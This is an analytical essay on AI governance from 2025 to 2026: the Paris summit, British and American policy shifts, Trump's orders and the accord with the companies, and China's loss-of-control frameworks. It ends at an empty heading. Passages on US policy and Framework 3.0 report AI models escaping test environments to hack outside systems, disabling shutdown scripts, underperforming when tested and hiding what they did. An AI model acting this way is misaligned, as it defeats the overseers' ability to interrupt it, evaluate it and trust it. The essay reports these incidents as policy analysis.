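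- Africa: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa
- Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Thailand
- European Union: all 27 members
- Rest of Europe and the Caucasus: Armenia, Monaco, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine, the Vatican
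- Middle East: the United Arab Emirates

Much of the apparent doubling in support since Bletchley comes from counting EU members individually. Of the 58 countries, 43 had already backed the Declaration at Bletchley, either in their own name or through the EU, and New Zealand had joined it since. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley but not the ministers' statement in Seoul, all signed in Paris.

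The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are the six of the original 28 Bletchley countries missing from the list of signatories. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, says that several Bletchley countries besides the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. "Refused" may be too strong, because Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* says only that the other four had not signed, and the Élysée told reporters on the day that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

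### The British explanation

The United Kingdom had started the summits, so its refusal was more surprising than that of the United States. Downing Street said the text did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). The government also said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A spokesman denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States.

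Ministers kept to these words for months. The science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated them almost exactly in a written answer on 26 February (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In March, Clark (2025) added in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain had "worked hard" to get language balancing opportunity with security but could not agree on every part. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce. In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove, and Lord Vallance offered to write to her with the precise details (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Tuesday 29th April 2025*). When another minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a different peer in July, she gave the same two reasons but did not specify the disputed wording.

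Both complaints are accurate. The statement never mentions national security, and it supports two UN bodies without explaining what they would do. But these complaints may not be why Britain refused to sign, since it had been content with a vague declaration at Bletchley Park. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

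The word "opportunity" also allows another explanation. UKAI, a trade body, told the BBC that it cautiously welcomed the refusal, because it questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for energy and wanted to keep working closely with American partners. Britain signed the separate agreement on sustainability, so environmental language alone probably wasn't the obstacle. The wish to stay close to Washington is a more plausible reason, since Britain was trying at the time to keep on good terms with the Trump administration, which had just announced tariffs on steel.

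### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

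The renaming makes the official explanation for Paris more believable. The institute studies the dangers that the Paris statement leaves out, and the government announced new teams and partnerships within three days, so it had presumably been planning them before the summit. But the change would also have suited a government trying to please the Trump administration, which did not much like the word "safety" or work on bias. Birtwistle linked the two decisions in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, describing a government that "appears to be pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

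The government's statements on loss of control are a better test of its position than the institute's name, because "security" could easily have come to mean only protection against criminals, terrorists and hostile states. The press release from Munich does not mention it. But ten days later, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle's (2025) statement to Parliament, cited the *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Kyle had no need to raise the subject if he only wanted to match the mood in Washington. By 2026 the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, still defined its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

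The British government probably did think the statement was weak on security, and it kept most of its concern about extreme risks. The public record does not show whether it would still have refused to sign if the United States had signed.

### What a refusal can mean

The American government gave no official reason for refusing. Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation, and CSIS reported that Washington disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had declined "apparently for contrary reasons". On the official British account, Britain refused because the text was too weak on security, not because it opposed AI safety. The United States seems to have found the text too restrictive.

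The signatures were also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that Britain and America should have signed because the statement pushed speculative risks to the margins. Although they disagreed completely about catastrophic risk, both thought that signing would help to downgrade it. Most of the 58 governments probably did not see it that way. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), for example, presented the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. China's signature therefore shows that it could accept a text about access and development, but it is weak evidence of China's view of catastrophic risk.

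### A missed chance or a correction

Safety researchers criticised the summit sharply. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" (quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*). Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report, said that, given the science, leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the opportunity, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, described presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks held in hotels around the city, and discussion of Bengio's report in a back room.

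Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, including those for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly by controlling the chip supply chain. Agreement on this last aim was unlikely because the summit's organisers hoped China would sign.

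People more concerned with present harms were not much happier. Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute thought the statement failed to deal with the "real-world risks and harms" that researchers could already see. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique complained that words such as "inclusive" mean nothing without a shared definition, though she welcomed the work on energy. France had moved away from the focus on remote dangers that critics of Bletchley had complained about, but had not done much more about present harms.

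Bouverot defended the summit by saying it had two jobs. She told French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" and everything to help AI develop well. The organisers could also point out that they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and that people around the world had asked for a say in how AI is designed and governed. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, thought the right people were having the right conversations in Paris, even if the official results showed little progress.

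The defence is convincing on the guest list and on access, which matters more to most countries than frontier testing does, but it is weak on safety. The organisers had promised in their press kit to address serious risks from malicious use, yet the leaders' statement doesn't mention them. France could have kept its whole agenda on jobs, energy and public interest AI and still included one sentence from the Bletchley Declaration about serious risks.

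Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a different lesson from the failure. He thought India, the next host, should not try to combine extreme risks with inclusion and growth in one programme, because the result would be weak on all of them. He wanted a separate process for the security risks of the most advanced models, starting with the British and American institutes and later adding other countries. Some European officials had lost patience with the format and told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

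## The United States' turn away from safety language and international rules

The United States refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Donald Trump, on his first day back as president, repealed the executive order that had set American policy on AI safety. A government can stop using the word "safety", stop worrying about particular dangers, or stop accepting international rules without doing the others, so the two decisions do not necessarily mean that the United States gave up on AI safety, as commentators often say. The Trump administration avoided the word for most of 2025 and the first half of 2026, then started using it again, while its opposition to international rules grew. It kept a government body to test models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and in 2026 it added a second system for testing their hacking ability.

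### Biden's order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed the White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the Bletchley summit. Its first principle was that AI must be "safe and secure", which called for standardised tests of systems before use. The order also defined a class of powerful models partly by the dangers they might pose: making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden's officials put this last danger, loss of control, into American policy almost seven months before the ministers in Seoul described it.

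Biden promised to promote safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors", which plainly meant China. His administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, though the United States has not ratified it. Even under Biden, the United States never accepted a binding international limit on frontier models.

The same order covered racial equity, workplace surveillance, trade unions and consumer protection. The 2024 Republican platform attacked it for imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. Including these subjects probably did more to discredit the word "safety" among Republicans than anything in the sections on weapons.

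Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. This ended a requirement for AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government, which Trump called overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. Three days later he signed a second order, which made American dominance in AI the goal of policy and called for an action plan. It also required officials to review every rule and action under Biden's order, according to legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

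The repeal left in place the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements left out some frontier companies and did not require anyone to publish test results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

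### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the conference's title a couple of years earlier. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His four aims were to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid regulation that might kill the industry as it took off, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure workers benefited from it. He criticised European digital rules and warned other governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states.

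Vance also argued that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain.

Vance's speech is good evidence that the administration disliked the word "safety" and the regulation it associated with the term. It is much weaker evidence of the administration's views on catastrophic risk, because Vance did not discuss engineered viruses or systems that escape human control. The US refusal to sign the Paris statement does not clarify those views either, since the statement contained no language on catastrophe.

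### A new name for the American institute

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he also told the centre to make voluntary agreements with companies and to evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre would also study foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and oppose what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

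Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, all of which Biden's order had named, therefore remained official concerns after the institute was renamed, but Lutnick's list omitted evasion of human control. The word "demonstrable" may be the reason, because in mid-2025 most of the evidence for that danger came from laboratory experiments. Dropping the word "safety" did not by itself require dropping the subject, since the British government had renamed its own institute four months earlier and continued to warn about loss of control.

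### The Action Plan and Trump's 2025 speech to the UN

The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Most of it promotes growth through fewer rules, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American chips and models to allies. It also proposes that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, so that a dangerous design is harder to turn into a living pathogen.

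The plan came closer to addressing loss of control than Lutnick had. It acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how frontier models work, which makes the models hard to rely on in defence, and it called for research into interpretability and control. Although the administration had just removed "safety" from the institute's name, it was proposing to fund some of the work that safety researchers do.

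The plan was hostile to international rules. It said that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct or cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also said that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It favoured cooperation among like-minded countries, mostly through exports and shared controls on chips.

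Two months later Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspection system. He said an AI system that "everyone can trust" would help verify compliance. The danger he described was reckless research on viruses overseas, not pathogens designed with AI. He presented AI as part of the remedy, although he added that it could be dangerous as well as useful. He also hoped that the UN could play a constructive role. The proposal suggests that he could support enforcing an international rule on weapons while opposing one on AI itself. The next day, in the Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI.

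### New Delhi and the scientific report

Kratsios led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and repeated the position there: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI could not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and central control, and he offered other countries American technology for building their own systems. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which was voluntary. Washington was apparently willing to accept a shared document about AI if it required little and did not move towards rules.

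The United States did not back the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out earlier that month, although it had supported the project from the start under Biden. According to Bengio, American officials commented on drafts of the new edition, but their government declined to endorse the final version. The report reviews evidence and recommends no policies, so endorsing it would not have meant agreeing to any rule. The decision is more telling than the refusal in Paris because it involved no such commitment and directly concerned catastrophic risk, including loss of control. Still, the United States may have objected more to the multilateral project than to the report's findings.

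### Testing returns in 2026

The administration's view of testing changed after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with advanced hacking ability. An earlier document had called for a government review of up to 90 days, CIO Dive reported, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long. The White House planned a signing in May but dropped it, according to WUSF's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

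Trump finally signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, chosen jointly with officials. The aim is to let the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks find and repair weaknesses early.

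Every step is voluntary for the companies, and the order rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety (such as aligning systems with human values) to AI security (protection against threats such as cyberattacks).

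The order's wording fits that description, since it does not use the word "safety" or mention biological weapons or loss of control. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that does address control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the AI they use to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. This is close to what safety researchers want, but it covers only the government's own systems. Part of the concern is about suppliers, since the memorandum forbids any company to keep the power to switch off or degrade a system that American forces depend on.

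The administration's voluntary June order had given it no way to stop a release, but a week after the memorandum it found one in export control law. On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and to stop foreign nationals from using them. He feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might obtain the models and that people might use them for cyberattacks, according to the Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic cut off all its customers to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

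The White House finished the testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It did not publish the framework, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still secret in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban could complicate governments' plan to share test results, which the United States had supported at Bletchley.

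### The speech against a "globalist scheme"

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and open their laboratories fully to independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump replied on his social network, calling the existential threat a "hoax" and saying the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

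Ten days after the essay, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming, and mocked the idea that "AI is going to kill us all". The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that he also announced his government would now call the technology "super intelligence". He chose the term because "artificial" sounded fake, but safety researchers usually use it for systems far more capable than people, the kind they worry about most.

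Trump acknowledged some risk in the speech. He called AI amazing but added that "we have to be careful", according to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). He also promised to lead "safely and responsibly" and to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

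The choice of the Justice Department suggests a focus on people who misuse AI. In a June order, Trump had already told prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. A week after the speech, he said the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department would "nab" people who did not use frontier models for good. Prosecution could work against misuse, but it is much harder to apply to the incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

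### The accord with the companies

On 29 September, one week after rejecting international control, Trump signed a safety agreement with six companies, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The other signatories were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

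Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls must monitor models' "capabilities and alignment", and that the staff in charge must have enough power to make sure models do not hack into technical systems. Within about two weeks, Trump had called the existential threat a hoax and signed a text on alignment. The two are compatible, because a model that breaks into another company's servers is a serious problem even if nobody thinks it will end civilisation. But the accord covers systems acting on their own, which the June order left out.

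Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no enforcement mechanism, though it says that turning its steps into law might make sense over time. The published terms contain no capability thresholds and no promise to halt a model. All the signatories except Nvidia had accepted both in Seoul. However, the accord calls for more formal outside checking than the Seoul commitments did. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined in Seoul, did not sign.

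Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected hacking incidents to have more serious consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race that he thought was pushing companies into unsafe decisions. Rugaber and colleagues also found that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

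On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office among the force's members. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the first deadlines, which the White House published after meeting the six companies in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor "model safety", hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

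This was a shift from Vance's speech in both language and substance. A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year will have missed a public deadline, but it will face no penalty, and the audits themselves have no deadline yet. The White House also set these standards with American companies alone. Even with the new task force and the deadlines, it still refused to accept international oversight.

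### What changed and what persisted

| Date | American position | The word "safety" | Dangers addressed | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Central | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Seeks shared principles, including with competitors |
| February 2025 | Vance in Paris | Rejected as the theme | No catastrophic danger discussed | Refuses to sign a non-binding statement |
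| June 2025 | Renaming of the institute | Removed from the name | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Opposes "unnecessary" foreign regulation |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Marginal | Cyberattacks and weapons; research on control | Hostile to rules from UN and other bodies |
| June 2026 | Order on testing and security memorandum | Absent | Cyberattacks; control of the government's own systems | None proposed |
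| September 2026 | Trump at the UN | "Safely and responsibly" | Mocks fears of extinction, urges care | Rejects a "globalist scheme" |
| September–December 2026 | Accord and deadlines | Returns | Hacking by models, alignment | None: an agreement with American companies |

Cyber risk is the clearest continuity between Biden and Trump. Both treated it as a reason to test models, and by 2026 Trump had given the work to the National Security Agency and set up a more elaborate process than Biden's institute had. Concern about biological weapons also persisted, in CAISI's duties and in the Action Plan, but the 2026 order did not cover it, so a model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would not cross the order's threshold.

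US policy was least consistent on loss of control. Biden's order named it, Lutnick's list omitted it, and the Action Plan treated it as a research problem. The accord included it again after several companies disclosed incidents. The administration seems to accept the danger when it takes the form of a hacking incident but to reject it when people describe it as a threat to humanity.

### The administration's reasons and the replies

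Trump's main reason is competition with China. He portrays AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". The United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump made clear he did not want to go much further: "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading." The argument has some force, because a limit that only one side observed would help the other, and nobody has shown that outsiders could reliably verify Chinese compliance. But Trump also says the United States is leading "by a lot", and a country with a large lead risks less by spending a few extra months on testing than one that is barely ahead.

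Amodei accepts the aim of winning but disputes the method. After the White House meeting, he said he wanted to "win safely" and that AI had "very real risks". Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before, his company had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. These men would lose money from a slowdown, at least in the short run, which gives their warnings some weight. They also don't fit Trump's claim that the people warning about AI are the same ones who warned about the climate.

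The second reason is economic growth. Trump refuses to stifle AI, which he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and investment in data centres has lifted the economy and the stock market. Huang denied that safety and innovation conflict at all, but testing takes time, and the industry itself lobbied against a 90-day review. Pascal raised the more serious objection that the companies gain from speed while the public bears much of the risk.

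Vance had warned that established companies might use safety rules for their own benefit, but in September 2026 the administration let them write the standards themselves. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

The third reason is sovereignty, the view that no foreign body should decide what Americans may build. Under the June memorandum, intelligence agencies must give priority to studying foreign AI governance and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. Altman and Amodei took a different position by going to brief the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech. An OpenAI spokesperson expected Altman to stress international cooperation at the briefing.

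Other governments have a further reply, because Washington refuses to share control of American AI with them but can end their access overnight. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when Lutnick's order cut off foreign users, and it had to work out what the order meant for its citizens. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, since allies were supposed to be using the models for cyberdefence at that moment.

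## China's position on loss of control

Chinese officials have been more consistent about loss of control than the Trump administration. A Chinese standards committee has warned every year since 2024 that AI might escape human control, and Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". But China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which described that danger in detail, and in September 2026 its diplomats dismissed the calls for a slowdown.

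### What the Chinese words mean

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), has no settled meaning in AI policy. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from a security research centre in Beijing, distinguishes two senses: a machine stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to direct and manage it. A warehouse robot that crashes into a shelf is out of control in the first sense only, because someone can still switch it off.

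Officials use the word in both senses and in at least one more. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes an official warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This refers to the risk that terrorists could learn from AI how to build such weapons, which is a misuse risk. An English reader who counted every "loss of control" in Chinese policy would therefore overestimate how much of it concerns AI acting on its own.

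The official English translation can also understate the concern. Xi asked his audience to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. "Secondary" sounds minor, but the Chinese word, *yansheng* (衍生), is closer to "derived". The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the standards committee TC260, uses the word for AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics, and puts the possibility of AI breaking away from human control in this category.

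*Anquan* (安全) causes the most confusion, because it means both safety and security. On the title page of Framework 3.0, the official English translates it as "Safety" in the document's name and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that deceives its operators, a foreign hacker, or a blocked shipment of chips.

### From the 2023 Initiative to Framework 3.0

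| Date | Text | Issued by | Legal force | On AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | None | AI should remain under human control |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Standards committee | Guidance | AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Shanghai conference hosted by China | None | Controllability as a principle, no scenario |
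| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Standards committee and emergency response centre | Guidance | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Treaty | "Safe" AI as a general aim |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Standards committee | Guidance | AI that improves itself might outrun human control |

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls on developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk from a state research institute, highlights the Initiative's call to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The Initiative treats control as one of several desirable qualities and does not explain how people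 might lose it.

The standards committee TC260 drafts many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. It wrote the first framework to put the Initiative into practice, according to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The committee could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to a summary of the key passage in a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

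This passage appeared less than four months after the Seoul ministers' statement and went further by mentioning models that become self-aware or seek power. But the committee hedged with "cannot rule out", which commits it to very little about how likely the scenario is.

Framework 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and gave it a separate principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, its remedies include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a rule that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when its behaviour crosses a set limit. These measures are sensible for the systems of 2025, but they would do little against an AI of the kind the committee describes, which would presumably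 try to disable them.

Framework 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, addresses that problem more directly. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The committee names no company, though the last case closely resembles the OpenAI incident of July. It concludes, as most safety researchers would, that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and their evaluations harder to trust.

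The preface warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology will exceed "human foresight and control". The committee also commits to studying guidelines on AI's "catastrophic risks" that could win general agreement. The answer to the first two of the four questions is therefore yes, in plainer words than in any summit text since Seoul. The committee's remedies are more conventional. Its principle on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which repeats Xi's July speech almost word for word, and its longest appendix covers the management of AI agents.

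### How much force the frameworks have at home

None of the three frameworks is law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described Framework 3.0 as a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies, even though it imposes no duty. Wen suggested that companies that follow it may also gain their customers' trust. Such a yardstick probably matters more in China, where the Cyberspace Administration has wide discretion, than voluntary guidance would in the United States.

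The frameworks can also lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer compare them to American guidance on managing AI risk, but expect China to turn its version into standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for such standards four months after the first framework. Some of the standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

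Labelling, however, has little to do with loss of control. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they expect that to continue. Framework 2.0 lists loss of control as one of nearly thirty risks, so it is hard to tell how much weight officials give it.

Regulators have come closest to specific rules on loss of control in their joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and leave the final decision with the user. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. This seems to mean an agent misbehaving while it runs, which is the milder sense of *shikong*.

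In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional tests of safety guardrails. The report also describes a planned system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but Beijing has not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants placed inside AI companies.

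### The Action Plan and the Shanghai organisation

China's texts for foreign audiences contain much less about loss of control. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for risk assessment, tiered management and sharing information about threats, but most of it covers infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. At the same conference, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

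The World AI Cooperation Organization took a year to set up. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders that signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

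WAICO is the only one of these projects that rests on a treaty, but its members seem to have promised very little about how they develop AI. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) list its three areas of work as helping developing countries build AI capacity, promoting industrial and scientific cooperation, and supporting the UN's role. They write that membership will place no "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development. A summary by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. WAICO could one day use its standards work to agree on tests for dangerous capabilities, but neither account mentions such tests.

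According to its published programme, WAICO will mostly train people and match suppliers with buyers, not test models, so one prediction about its role looks doubtful. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the specialist newsletter Geopolitechs published after Framework 2.0 came out, expected WAICO to replace a Chinese network of safety researchers as the country's main organisation for AI safety work abroad, the counterpart of the British and American institutes.

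Framework 3.0 links the domestic and foreign projects. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* called only for "open platforms" and broad consensus. By 2026 the committee had named WAICO as an authoritative platform for governance, which gives the organisation a possible role in safety that its own programme hardly mentions.

### What China has signed

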